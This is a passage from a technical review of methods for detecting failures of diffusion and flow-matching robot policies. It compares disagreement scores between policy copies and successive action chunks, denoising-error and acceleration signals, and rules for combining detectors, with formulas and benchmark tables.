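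In this example, half of the divergence builds up after flow time $1/(1+\sqrt v)$, which is 0.91 for a standard deviation of 0.1. A policy that takes ten steps last evaluates its field at 0.9. Summing over those ten steps gives $39D^2$ instead of $50D^2$ for a standard deviation of 0.1, and $76D^2$ instead of $200D^2$ for 0.05. The practical score therefore understates disagreement between precise copies and is better for ranking situations than for measuring information.

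The upper bound is also loose. With two copies, the mutual information cannot exceed one bit, or 0.69 nats (the unit used here), while the average KL divergence has no limit. The table again uses $-1$ for left and $+1$ for right, with a standard deviation of 0.1 around each route.

| First copy | Second copy | Mutual information | Average KL between copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | Even split | 0 | 0 |
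| 70% right, 30% left | 30% right, 70% left | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Always right, around 1.0 | Always right, around 1.1 | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| Always left | Always right | 0.69 | 200 |

The first row, which sample spread gets wrong, has a disagreement score of zero. In the last row, the score is very large even though neither copy is about to fail if both routes are good. This could happen in practice, since *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* found that single training runs can settle almost entirely on one of two equally valid directions. Copies that start from the same pretrained network probably favor the same direction more often than copies trained from scratch.

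### Making the copies and running the score

Training a generalist policy from scratch several times would be too expensive. Römer and colleagues take one pretrained base policy and fine-tune it two or more times on the same data, shuffling the data differently each time. One copy controls the robot and the others only provide velocities for comparison. At run time, the score is

$$\mathrm{VFD}(o) = \frac{1}{(M-1)B}\sum_{m=2}^{M}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\sum_{\ell}\frac{s_\ell}{1-s_\ell}\,\Delta s_\ell\,\big\lVert v_1(A_b^{s_\ell},o,s_\ell)-v_m(A_b^{s_\ell},o,s_\ell)\big\rVert^2$$

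where $v_1$ is the learned field of the acting copy, $v_m$ that of another copy, $B$ the number of chunks, and $\Delta s_\ell$ the spacing between the flow times $s_\ell$. The default is two copies, eight chunks and four flow times.

The following results are for SmolVLA, a generalist policy with 550 million parameters, on three real tasks. It needs 170 milliseconds to generate a chunk without monitoring.

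| Models compared | Flow times | Chunks | Balanced accuracy | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four copies | 4 | 8 | 0.78 | 251 ms |
| Two copies | 4 | 8 | 0.73 | 89 ms |
| Two copies | 1 | 8 | 0.72 | 49 ms |
| Two copies | 1 | 1 | 0.70 | 32 ms |
| One policy and a perturbed version | 1 | 1 | 0.68 | 29 ms |

The robot executed 15 actions per chunk at 15 actions a second, so each chunk lasted one second and an extra 89 milliseconds per inference is acceptable. Training and storing a second model is a larger burden, which the method in the last row avoids. For that method, Römer and colleagues added random noise to the policy's own weights, scaled to the spread of the weights in each part of the network, and kept the noise fixed.

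Balanced accuracy depends on the noise level. It was between 0.66 and 0.68 at several settings, but too much noise in the vision-language part brought it below 0.46, which is worse than chance. Perturbing only the part that generates actions gave at most 0.62, so much of the useful disagreement seems to come from how the models represent the scene and the instruction.

They also tried a Laplace approximation, a statistical method that estimates which other weights would fit the data about equally well. Even for the last layer alone, it took about five hours per model, while fine-tuning a second copy took 30 minutes. The resulting scores also followed the policy's success rates less closely.

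### Does the disagreement follow failure?

The failure-detection tests used Push-T, LIBERO-Plus and the three real-robot tasks: putting a bowl on a plate, stacking a bowl on three others, and putting a Lego brick in a drawer and closing it. In the real-robot tests, unfamiliar objects such as fruit or a pan lay in the background. Thresholds came from 20 successful rollouts per task in simulation and 10 on the robot. The best competing method was logpZO, which learns what the policy's internal encodings of its observations normally look like and flags unusual ones.

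| | Push-T | LIBERO-Plus | Real tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test rollouts | 200 | 1,800 | 152 | – |
| Policy's success rate | 20% | 49% | 56% | – |
| VFD, balanced accuracy | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| logpZO, balanced accuracy | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| VFD, true positive rate | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| VFD, true negative rate | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| logpZO, true negative rate | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.58 |

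VFD also had a higher average than STAC and ACE. Its advantage over logpZO comes from scenes that look unfamiliar but where the policy succeeds. On LIBERO-Plus, logpZO raised an alarm in 63% of successful rollouts and VFD in 34%, which is still high.

VFD raised alarms later than logpZO, though. On the real tasks, its average normalized detection time was 0.51, about halfway through the longest rollout, compared with 0.14 for logpZO. Timestep-wise accuracy, which is higher when alarms come earlier, was almost equal on average, at 0.60 for VFD and 0.59 for logpZO. Which method is preferable depends on whether a false alarm or a late one is worse.

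In a second test, Römer and colleagues checked whether disagreement at the start of a task predicts how often the policy succeeds at it. They ranked the benchmark's ten long tasks, called LIBERO-Long, by average VFD and by success rate, then compared the two rankings on a scale where 1 means that success rate always falls as average VFD rises.

| Policy | VFD | Spread of plans from shared noise | Distance between independently drawn plans |
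|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| X-VLA | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| FastWAM | 0.44 | 0.27 | −0.12 |

All three scores compare copies of a policy, so the differences in their performance come from the method of comparison. Comparing independently drawn plans works worst, as one would expect if ordinary sampling noise hides the disagreement. Starting both copies from the same noise works better, and comparing velocities works better still.

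Neither test shows that VFD measures uncertainty from limited training data, because a difficult task can have a high score for other reasons. Römer and colleagues found more direct evidence in a toy problem. They trained five small networks on inputs from a ring-shaped region. The correct output distribution was an equal mixture of two bell curves whose centres depended on the input. Both VFD and the networks' actual error were high far from the ring, where there were no training data.

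They also used the score to choose new demonstrations. If it measures a lack of knowledge, demonstrations of high-scoring situations should be especially useful. In Push-T, choosing by VFD beat choosing by the shared-noise score in nine of ten paired training runs, with average final success rates of 59% and 54%. On the real robot, average success after 150 new demonstrations was 47% with VFD and 39% with random choice, the best alternative. With 30 rollouts per evaluation, the real-robot difference could be due to chance, but VFD also did better in simulation for all three generalist policies.

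### Testing a policy on its own plans

A second copy may be unnecessary if one network's internal calculations reveal enough. The denoising error, which reached 94% accuracy in the Close Box test by Agia and colleagues, measures how badly a diffusion policy estimates fresh noise $\varepsilon$ added to its own plan $A$:

$$L(o) = \mathbb{E}_{A,\varepsilon,i}\left[\left\lVert \varepsilon-\varepsilon_\theta\!\left(o,\sqrt{\bar\alpha_i}\,A+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_i}\,\varepsilon,\,i\right)\right\rVert^2\right]$$

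The factor $\bar\alpha_i$ sets how much of the plan remains at noise level $i$. Agia and colleagues averaged the error over 256 plans and ten random noise levels. This method avoids repeating the whole denoising process, and they describe the computation required as negligible.

To compute the reconstruction error, the policy must also remove the noise, starting from noise levels 5, 10, 25 and 50. Each reconstruction can take about as much computation as generating the plan. This score caught only 37% of the Close Box failures when it used the current observation, compared with 92% when it used the previous one.

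The same rescaling of the boxes made the denoising error a worse failure detector, cutting the share of successes without an alarm from 94% to 37%. Since the change improved one score but worsened a closely related one, the good Close Box results may depend a lot on the task.

A low denoising error does not mean that a policy knows what it is doing. Even a perfect network cannot recover the noise exactly, because different combinations of plan and noise give the same noisy chunk. For plans that follow a Gaussian with variance $v$, the smallest possible error for each number in the plan is

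$$\frac{\bar\alpha_i v}{\bar\alpha_i v+1-\bar\alpha_i}$$

The score rises as the plans spread out. If the plans instead form two tight groups far apart, a lightly noised plan can still be matched to its group, so having two groups adds almost nothing to the score. The score therefore measures local ambiguity, meaning how much plans vary around the one drawn. Gaps in what the network has learned affect the score only indirectly, when an unfamiliar observation makes the plans scatter or the noise estimates fit them badly. A network that has thoroughly learned the wrong plan has a low error.

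*Diff-DAgger* uses this error to decide when a robot should ask an expert to take over. For each plan, it averages the error over 512 random combinations of noise and noise level. The robot asks for help when this average exceeds the 99th percentile of the errors on the training data (the 90th in one task), usually for two plans in a row. The threshold comes from demonstrations, so the method needs no calibration rollouts. However, Agia and colleagues had found that calibrating STAC on demonstrations caused many false alarms.

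The main comparison is with the variance of actions across five separately trained diffusion policies. Each row covers 100 simulated rollouts of policies that succeed about half the time.

| Task | Denoising error, TPR | Denoising error, TNR | Variance across policies, TPR | Variance across policies, TNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking cubes | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| Pushing a T-shape, one expert | 0.83 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
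| Pushing a T-shape, two experts | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.90 |

The two experts in the last row turn the T-shape in opposite directions. According to the paper, this makes the five policies disagree even on training data, which raises the threshold, so real failures go undetected. This is good evidence against comparing single actions between copies. It is weaker evidence against VFD, which compares velocities at the same noisy chunk and was not part of the test.

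Diff-DAgger also raised false alarms in 48% of successes with two experts. This could be because its threshold was lower in that task, so the result does not show that the denoising error reacts to the choice of direction. The paper also reports a fourth task, plugging in a charger, but the rival methods' accuracies there do not fall between their true positive and true negative rates, which is impossible. The paper's headline averages include those figures.

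Diff-DAgger takes much less computing time than the five-policy method. In the pushing task, inference was 3.8 times faster and setting the threshold was 48 times faster. In one plugging rollout, Diff-DAgger triggered a request for help after 9.1 seconds, when the charger began to slip, while the five-policy method never triggered one and the rollout ran out of time.

### The shape of the path from noise to plan

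Rao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty*, found a signal that costs nothing extra. If a flow-matching policy is completely certain, every noise sample leads to the same plan, in a straight line and at constant speed. Let $\hat A(s)$ be the average plan compatible with the partly noisy chunk at flow time $s$. The acceleration along the path is then

$$\frac{dv}{ds} = \frac{1}{1-s}\,\frac{d\hat A}{ds}$$

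so the velocity changes only when the expected plan changes on the way. Their score, *denoising acceleration*, adds up the changes in velocity over the first $p$ steps and divides by the average speed:

$$\mathrm{accel}_p = \frac{p\sum_{\ell=1}^{p-1}\lVert v_\ell-v_{\ell-1}\rVert}{\sum_{\ell=0}^{p-1}\lVert v_\ell\rVert}$$

The policy calculates all these velocities anyway. For failure detection, Rao and colleagues leave out the last step, where numerical errors can be large.

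The score is a proxy for the spread of sampled plans. For narrow distributions, its expected value is proportional to the variance of the plans. Across twelve combinations of model and benchmark, its rank correlation with the spread of resampled plans was 0.38 to 0.83 for the full path. The score therefore also rises when several plans are valid, as it did when a robot could pass obstacles by several routes. Unfamiliar scenes often bend the path too, so one cannot tell from the score alone which of the two caused the rise.

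Acceleration detected failures well given how little it requires. With thresholds set for 10% false alarms, it detected 66% of failures on average across four generalist policies and two benchmarks, ranging from 40% to 87%. Diff-DAgger's denoising error detected 52% on average, ranging from 16% to 86%. SAFE averaged 68% but needs labelled failures. Acceleration did comparatively badly on a poorly trained policy, possibly because the policy's velocity field was irregular even when nothing was wrong.

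Ben-Ami, Netzer and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Action Horizon Selection via Flow-Field Uncertainty*, measure how strongly the velocity field pulls neighbouring chunks together. If neighbours converge on the same plan, little is left undecided. For a chunk of $H$ actions with $D$ components each, the variance that remains at flow time $s$ is

$$U(s) = \frac{(1-s)^2}{s}\left[HD+(1-s)\,\mathrm{div}\,v_\theta\right]$$

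The divergence $\mathrm{div}\,v_\theta$ is negative where the field contracts. If the policy is completely certain, the divergence equals $-HD/(1-s)$ and $U$ is zero. The program estimates the divergence by measuring how the velocity responds to 40 small random changes in the chunk.

They evaluate $U$ at $s=0.9$, when the plan is nearly complete. With routes at $-1$ and $+1$, the partly noisy values lie around $-0.9$ and $+0.9$ with noise of only 0.1, so the route is already clear. The score therefore measures the ambiguity around the chosen route, not the choice between routes.

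For a Gaussian, the remaining variance at this flow time also cannot exceed 0.012 per number. Increasing the standard deviation of the plans from 0.1 to 1 only about doubles it, so it would not separate badly scattered plans from moderately scattered ones very well.

Ben-Ami and colleagues use the score to choose the execution horizon $k$, not to raise alarms. They calculate $U$ for each future action and cut the chunk where the running average rises most sharply, subject to a minimum length. On LIBERO-Pro, which moves objects away from their usual positions, this gave a success rate of 49.2%, compared with 48.7% when the horizon was based on the entropy of 20 sampled chunks and 47.2% when it was fixed at ten actions. The gains are small, but each inference took 204 milliseconds, compared with 583 using sampled entropy. Plain inference took 68 milliseconds.

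Ignoring valid choices helped most clearly in a task with two moka pots, where the robot may start with either. Sampled entropy rose much more than $U$ did. Both methods succeeded in 75% of rollouts, but the one using $U$ replanned 15% less often. STAC would be awkward to use on a robot that varies $k$ in this way, because the overlap changes each time and STAC's detection rate depends heavily on $k$.

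### Errors that the copies share

Two copies fine-tuned from one base may make the same mistakes. If the base confuses two objects and the fine-tuning data do not correct this, both copies will reach for the wrong object and VFD will be low. Scores from a single network also miss this kind of error. Rao and colleagues describe a robot that turned on the wrong burner instead of turning off the right one, while its denoising acceleration stayed low. A second copy would help detect such an error only if it happened to learn a different interpretation of the instruction.

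The derivation assumes that the copies are a fair sample of all the models that fit the training data. But fine-tuning again on shuffled data produces only models close to the base model, so the copies can agree where other equally plausible models would disagree.

VFD caught only 30% of failures in the drawer task and 38% in Push-T. Its balanced accuracy in the drawer task was 0.60, well below logpZO's 0.71. Shared errors may explain some of the missed failures, but a shared pretrained base is an unlikely cause in Push-T, because the small policy used there had no pretrained base. That policy learned from only 50 demonstrations and succeeded in a fifth of its rollouts. Its copies probably disagreed during successful rollouts too, which would have raised the threshold for flagging a failure.

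Two other results suggest that the copies' errors are at least partly independent. Using four copies instead of two raised balanced accuracy on the real tasks from 0.73 to 0.78. Adding copies cannot reveal an error they all share, so some of the misses must have come from comparing only two. When Römer and colleagues reworded the instructions for LIBERO-Long, VFD rose as success fell, which would not happen if both copies always misread an instruction in the same way.

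Römer and colleagues did not test failure detection on the reworded instructions in LIBERO-Plus, because the policy succeeded in only 6% of those rollouts, which left successes and failures too unbalanced. Those failures would have been a hard test, since a misread instruction can lead to a confident plan for the wrong task. A more direct experiment would compare copies fine-tuned from one base model with copies fine-tuned from different base models on the same failures. The models would need to use the same action format and scaling for their velocities to be comparable. Römer and colleagues fine-tuned SmolVLA, X-VLA and FastWAM on the same simulated tasks, but each ensemble contained copies of only one model.

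## Which failures appear as disagreement and which do not

Two copies of a policy can share a mistake, and so can the successive plans of a single policy. A disagreement score can only warn of a failure if plans conflict or scatter along the way. Since plans can agree or conflict whether or not the task succeeds, there are four cases:

| | The task succeeds | The task fails |
|---|---|---|
| Plans agree | Two arms fold in the lids of a familiar box, and each plan continues the last | Two arms carry a cloth towards an object and let go too soon, exactly as planned |
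| Plans conflict | A robot changes its mind about which side of a T-shaped block to push, then finishes the job | An arm bumps into an oversized box, and its plans keep changing while it pushes against the lid |

A conflict during a success can cause a false alarm, while a failure without conflict goes unnoticed.

Agia and colleagues count every failure that is not erratic as confident, so the confident failures are a mixed group. In some, the robot puts an object in the wrong place, stalls or drifts away. In others, it does everything right but too slowly to finish within the test's time limit. Agia and colleagues acknowledge that dividing failures more finely might help to catch more of them.

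### How a failure produces disagreement

In the toy case by Chi and colleagues, disagreement on the overlap comes from an error in the policy's implicit forecast. Collisions usually cause such errors. If an arm touches a lid earlier than planned, the lid moves or the arm stops short, and the next plans start from a state that differs from the forecast. A slipping grip has the same effect. Because the disagreement appears only after contact, an alarm cannot prevent the first bump, but it may limit the damage.

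A policy that keeps switching between action modes can also produce conflicting plans when nothing unexpected has happened. Whether a score rises in that case depends on how the sampled plans are distributed. The table shows what the formulas imply for some idealized failures, and its entries are deductions rather than test results.

| Failure | STAC | ACE | Single-chunk difference |
|---|---|---|---|
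| Plans bunch tightly but swing from left to right between inferences | High | Low | High |
| Plans stay evenly split between left and right | Low | High | High about half the time |
| An object moves unexpectedly after a collision | High | High only if the new plans scatter | High |
| The robot reaches for the wrong target | Low | Low | Low |
| The robot drifts steadily off course | Low | Low | Low |
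| The robot stalls, with almost no motion planned | Low | Low | Low |

In the last three rows, the implicit forecast is correct. A gripper that reaches for the wrong cup arrives at the position in the old plan, and the new plan continues from there. During a drift, the old and new plans contain the same sideways motion.

Another reason the scores can miss an early release is that STAC, ACE and the ACC score from *VLA-FAIL* all leave out the command to open the gripper. Even if a policy's plans disagreed about when to let go, these scores would not show it directly.

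### STAC on confident failures

Agia and colleagues tested STAC on two sets of rollouts in which they expected mostly confident failures. In Cover Object, two simulated mobile robots must spread a cloth over more than 75% of a rigid object within 13 seconds. The policy learned from 50 scripted demonstrations, and in unfamiliar rollouts the object lies outside the range of positions in those demonstrations. There, the robots usually release the cloth before they reach the object. The policy succeeded in 98% of familiar rollouts and 3% of unfamiliar ones.

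The other set came from Close Box, where changing the box mainly produces confident failures. The policy succeeded in 85% of rollouts with familiar boxes and in none with unfamiliar ones.

| Score | Cover Object, TPR | Cover Object, TNR | Close Box, TPR | Close Box, TNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAC with MMD | 0.12 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| STAC with forward KL | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| STAC with reverse KL | 0.06 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
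| Closest-plan distance | 0.09 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| Variance of sampled plans | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

In Cover Object, STAC flagged 12% of failures and 7% of successes, which is barely better than chance. The published rates are consistent with STAC catching 4 of 34 failures, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval of 3% to 27% for the detection rate. Even the upper end is far below the 99% of erratic failures that STAC flagged in Close Box.

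Variance raised false alarms in 23% of successful rollouts but caught no failures, so the plans in the failed rollouts were, if anything, less scattered than usual. This is evidence against using sample spread in general to detect failures, although nobody has published a test of ACE on this task.

The 65% in Close Box is harder to interpret. The rates fit 34 detections among 52 failures, and pooling these with Cover Object gives 38 out of 86, the 44% that Agia and colleagues report for confident failures overall. But they sorted failures by the change they made to the scene, not by examining each rollout, so the Close Box set may contain many erratic failures. With unfamiliar boxes, STAC raised its alarms after an average of 9.1 seconds, sooner than the 14.7 seconds in the set of mainly erratic failures, so the failures it caught were probably quite erratic.

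The 44% depends on how the two tasks were mixed and is not a general detection rate for confident failures. The Cover Object figure better shows how STAC performs when plans actually agree. A cleaner test would have people label each failed rollout from video, without seeing the scores, and then compare detection rates by label.

### Failures sorted by policy and symptom

Some of the variation comes from the policy itself. In *How VLAs Fail Differently*, Gupta (2026) compared three kinds of policy in simulation. Diffusion Policy and VQ-BeT, which chooses from a learned set of discrete action codes, performed the Push-T task. ACT, which predicts chunks of continuous actions, had to pass a cube from one robot arm to another, controlling 14 joints in total.

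Gupta measured the executed motion, not the disagreement between chunks. The *reversal rate* is the share of timesteps and joints at which the action changes direction. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes. The table gives each measure's ROC-AUC for predicting failure, from 100 rollouts per policy in Push-T and 50 in the cube task.

| Measure | VQ-BeT | Diffusion Policy | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
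| Reversal rate | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Jerk | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Violations of a speed limit | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Share of timesteps spent stalled | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

VQ-BeT tends to fail with jerky motion, probably because it jumps between action codes. Gupta describes Diffusion Policy's failures as smooth but stalled. There is good evidence that they are smooth, since Diffusion Policy's average jerk was less than half of VQ-BeT's and jerk did not predict its failures. The evidence for stalling is weak, because Gupta counted only 117 stalled timesteps for Diffusion Policy, while the failed rollouts alone must contain about 25,000, and the stall rate predicted failure no better than chance.

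The reversal rate suggests instead that the gripper keeps moving back and forth while the block makes no progress. This would also explain why STAC detected most of the Push-T failures in which the block was stuck in the wrong orientation. The robot can keep moving when the task has stalled, but a disagreement score can detect the failure only if the robot is still changing its plans. Gupta calculated the reversal rate over complete rollouts, however, so the results do not show how early the back-and-forth motion starts.

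For generalist policies, *VLA-FAIL* sorts failures by symptom, though only qualitatively. Its disagreement score, ACC, did well when the robot made fast, jerky movements, as in the block-stacking and toy-kitchen tasks. A second score, which checks whether the policy's internal features look unfamiliar, tended to catch more failures when the robot retried the same action endlessly or fell back on "default" actions that did not fit the scene. ACC may miss endless retries because each retry can be a consistent plan.

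A robot's location can also reveal failures that occur without unstable actions or motion. *VoxelSBFL* (2026) divides the workspace into small cubes and uses recorded outcomes to find the ones that robots visit more often when they fail. Its ROC-AUC on held-out rollouts averaged 0.70 across four generalist policies. On a picking task, location predicted failure better than any of the seven measures of unstable actions or motion tested. This makes sense if many of the robots moved steadily to the wrong place. The method needs labelled failures, and its map of risky places may be less useful once someone rearranges the objects.

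### Why plans can agree and still be wrong

A policy that has learned a shortcut can fail without its sampled plans disagreeing. If the cup stood near the left edge of the table in every demonstration, a network can reproduce all of them by reaching for the left edge without locating the cup. When someone moves the cup, every sampled plan still goes left, and so does the next batch. Copies trained on the same demonstrations may well learn the same shortcut, and then comparing them does not help either. Agia's dissertation addresses such correlations by tracing a policy's successes and failures back to the demonstrations that most influenced them.

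Something similar may have happened in Cover Object. If the policy had learned roughly how far to carry the cloth, but not to check that the cloth had reached the object, it would release the cloth too soon when the object was farther away than usual. Agia and colleagues do not establish the cause.

A generalist policy may also ignore its instruction. If someone asks for the red block and the policy always picks up the blue one, its plans can still be very similar to one another and consistent over time. *VLA-FAIL* lists this among the failures its monitor can miss, along with robots that confidently stop. Gupta notes more generally that whether an action is right also depends on the observation and the instruction, so a monitor that uses only actions cannot detect a well-executed movement to the wrong target.

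Another test is to reword the instruction and check whether the plans change. This can help when the policy is sensitive to wording, but a policy that ignores the instruction will produce the same plan for every version. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) found that disagreement between reworded instructions had a ROC-AUC of about 0.60 at the first inference. This signal is weak, but temporal consistency cannot be scored at that point because there is no earlier chunk. By about the twelfth inference, temporal consistency had overtaken it, and the leading scores reached 0.70 to 0.79. The study covers one model and one kind of unfamiliar condition, but it shows a practical limit of overlap scores. A robot may choose the wrong object in its first plan, long before these scores become informative.

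The simplest failure for a disagreement score to miss is a stall, in which the policy commands almost no motion at every inference, so its outputs agree. The size of the planned motion and the elapsed time may reveal a stall, and ActProbe uses both alongside its overlap error. Huang and colleagues plotted which failed rollouts each detector caught for π0.5 on the RoboCasa household tasks. ActProbe's detections included those of the existing detectors, but the plot doesn't sort the failures by type, so it doesn't show how many were stalls.

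#### A shared error cancels out

Suppose a camera has been knocked sideways and every plan now aims 3 cm to the left. Jiang (2026), in *Median Temporal Ensembling*, proves that a whole family of scores cannot detect this kind of error. Let $x$ and $y$ be any two predictions for the same timestep, and let $b$ be an error that affects both equally. Then

$$(x+b)-(y+b)=x-y$$

A score that depends only on such differences therefore does not change, however large $b$ is. This applies to STAC, whose kernel uses only the distance between plans, and to ActProbe's overlap error. ACC also divides by the range of the planned motion, so its score stays exactly the same only if the error is constant over the overlap.

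By the same algebra, the variance of the samples does not change when they all shift together, and neither does ACE if its grid moves with them. The proof covers only the predictions, not the robot's subsequent motion. If the shifted plan makes the gripper hit something, later plans may still conflict.

Jiang also tested the problem in simulation, with a visual disturbance that stayed fixed in the scene and therefore affected successive predictions almost equally. The policy's success rate at putting a can in a bin fell to 4%. With thresholds set on 500 undisturbed rollouts, Rewind-IL's overlap score never raised an alarm, and ACC raised one in 2% of rollouts.

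The same scores still ranked disturbed rollouts above undisturbed ones quite well, with ROC-AUCs between 0.85 and 0.96. This can happen when a few unusually erratic successes push the alarm threshold above nearly all the failures, even if most successes score lower. The policy also failed when the disturbance varied from one inference to the next, but in that case its plans disagreed enough for both scores to raise alarms in 98% of rollouts in the can task.

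### Controllers that make plans match

Some controllers reduce the conflict between chunks so that the robot moves smoothly. *Temporal ensembling*, introduced with ACT, averages all available predictions for a timestep, weighting a prediction made $i$ inferences ago in proportion to $e^{-mi}$. Jiang used $m = 0.01$, which makes the weights nearly equal. With a prediction horizon of 16 and an execution horizon of 2, seven or eight chunks covered most timesteps.

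The averaging changes the robot's motion but not the individual chunks, so a monitor that stores the chunks can still compare them. If half the chunks go left at −1 and half go right at +1, the robot moves smoothly down the middle at 0, possibly into the obstacle, and a monitor that checks only the executed motion may miss the disagreement.

The score in *Rewind-IL* compares each new chunk with the averaged plan. Temporal ensembling only makes sense if overlapping chunks agree, and the score tests that assumption directly. Averaging also makes the comparison less noisy. If $n$ earlier chunks and the new one are independent draws from the same distribution with variance $V$, and the earlier chunks have equal weights, the expected squared difference is

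$$V\left(1+\frac{1}{n}\right)$$

The expected squared distance between a new chunk and the average of seven earlier chunks is $1.14V$, compared with $2V$ between two single chunks, where $V$ is the variance of one chunk. The benefit of averaging is clearest when the policy has one mode. If it has two, the average may lie between them, so even a good new chunk is some distance from the average.

*Rewind-IL* and Jiang both used overlap scores with temporal ensembling, and the scores can work there. Jiang does not compare the monitors with and without averaging, so the effect of averaging is unclear. Some generalist policies do not use temporal ensembling. Jiang notes that the π0 team tried it, found that it hurt performance, and now discards the unexecuted actions.

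*Real-time chunking* changes the action chunks themselves. The robot keeps moving while the policy computes the next chunk, so the controller fixes the first actions of the new chunk to those the robot will execute in the meantime. It also steers the later actions towards the old chunk as the policy generates them. There seem to be no published tests of disagreement scores under this kind of controller, so its effect on them can only be inferred.

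On the fixed actions, the difference between old and new plans is zero by construction. For the others, suppose that the controller produces a weighted average of the old plan $x$ and the plan $y$ that the policy would have chosen freely:

$$y' = wx + (1-w)y$$

The squared difference from the old plan is then $(1-w)^2\lVert x-y\rVert^2$. With $w = 0.8$, this is 4% of the original squared difference. Recalibration would also lower the threshold, so reducing every score by the same factor need not hurt detection. But real steering is unlikely to reduce scores so uniformly. If the policy has two modes, steering may move the new plan all the way into the old plan's mode. A policy that would otherwise switch repeatedly between modes would then look consistent.

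A monitor could avoid this problem by generating a separate plan without steering and using it only for comparison. That would require an extra sample at each inference, which removes much of the advantage of single-chunk scores. Anyone who adds a steering controller to a monitored robot should at least retest the score on recorded failures, because successful rollouts alone cannot show that conflicts have disappeared.

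### An alarm from either detector, or from both

Disagreement misses some failures, so most full monitoring systems add a second detector. Sentinel raises an alarm if either detector is triggered (an OR rule), while FIPER does so only if both are (an AND rule).

Suppose two detectors each catch 90% of failures and raise no alarm in 90% of successes, and their errors are independent. The OR rule catches 99% of failures but raises no alarm in only 81% of successes. The AND rule catches 81% of failures and raises no alarm in 99% of successes. Balanced accuracy is 0.90 either way. Any difference in balanced accuracy between the rules therefore has to come from how the detectors' errors are related and how good each detector is.

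#### Sentinel's OR rule

Sentinel pairs STAC with a vision-language model that receives the video so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. The model writes questions about what the robot and the objects are doing, answers them and decides whether the robot is failing. Agia and colleagues ran this check only twice per rollout, because confident failures tend to develop slowly and queries to commercial models can be expensive. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer.

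| Test | STAC, TPR / TNR | Video model, TPR / TNR | Either, TPR / TNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close Box, mainly erratic failures | 0.99 / 0.94 | 0.77 / 0.91 | 1.00 / 0.87 |
| Close Box, mainly confident failures | 0.65 / 0.97 | 0.88 / 0.89 | 0.96 / 0.86 |
| Cover Object | 0.12 / 0.93 | 0.85 / 0.93 | 0.88 / 0.89 |
| Push Chair, real robot | 0.80 / 0.90 | 0.90 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.90 |

The combination helps most where both kinds of failure occur. Across the two sets of mainly confident failures, it caught 93% of failures, while STAC alone caught 44%. On the mainly erratic failures, its detection rate was one percentage point higher than STAC's but its true-negative rate was seven points lower, so STAC alone was more accurate.

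The video results come from 2024 models and are now mainly of historical interest. The best model differed by task. In Cover Object, GPT-4o raised false alarms in 95% of successful runs, so Agia and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a majority vote over three prompts. In Close Box, Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised false alarms in 65% of successful runs, so they used GPT-4o. Picking the better model for each task probably made the combined results somewhat optimistic.

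A more basic weakness was that the video model's alarms came late. In Cover Object, they came 12 seconds into the 13 allowed for the task. Agia and colleagues argue that confident failures need no urgent response. That is true of a misplaced cloth, but a robot that confidently pours water beside a glass should stop at once.

They give several reasons for the OR rule. Without recorded failures, there is no good way to decide how to weight the detectors. The rule also lets a fast detector and a slow one work independently, and makes it easy to see which one raised an alarm. However, false alarms can add up. If each detector has a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, the combined rate can reach 10%. Keeping the combined rate at or below 5% by halving each detector's limit to 2.5% would take at least 39 successful calibration rollouts instead of 19, assuming that conformal thresholds work for both.

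#### FIPER's AND rule

FIPER's second detector measures how unfamiliar the observations are, using *random network distillation*. This method trains one small network to reproduce the outputs of another, whose random weights never change, on observations from successful rollouts. Their outputs match on familiar observations but usually differ on new ones, so the distance between the outputs serves as a novelty score. Both networks receive the policy's encoding of the camera images.

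Römer and colleagues reason that a policy can often handle an unfamiliar scene and that its plans can scatter for harmless reasons, but that scattered plans in an unfamiliar scene usually indicate a failure. They compared both rules under three kinds of threshold. The figures are averages over the five FIPER tasks.

| Rule | Threshold | TPR | TNR | Balanced accuracy | Detection time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
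| AND | Set separately for each moment | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| AND | Conformal band over time | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| AND | Constant | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| OR | Set separately for each moment | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.02 |
| OR | Conformal band over time | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| OR | Constant | 0.93 | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.20 |

AND is better than OR at every threshold. At the threshold with the best timestep-wise accuracy, AND catches 91% of failures and flags 35% of successes. OR catches every failure at the same threshold but also flags 95% of successes, which makes it almost useless.

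This mostly shows that the novelty score raises too many alarms to be used alone, not that AND is the better rule in general. ACE by itself flagged 44% of successes. If its settings were the same in both tests, the novelty score must have flagged at least 95 + 35 − 44 = 86% of them. This may be partly because Römer and colleagues trained the novelty detector and set its threshold on the same rollouts. Its scores on those rollouts would be unusually low, making the threshold too low as well.

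Because the novelty score is so permissive, the combined detector relies mostly on ACE. Adding the novelty score to ACE raised average balanced accuracy from 0.74 to 0.78, and about four fifths of that gain came from Push Chair, which has only 20 test rollouts. In Sorting, Stacking and Push-T, the gain was one percentage point or less.

#### What AND cannot recover

If $A$ stands for an alarm from ACE and $N$ for one from the novelty score, then for any set of failures

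$$P(A \text{ and } N) \le P(A)$$

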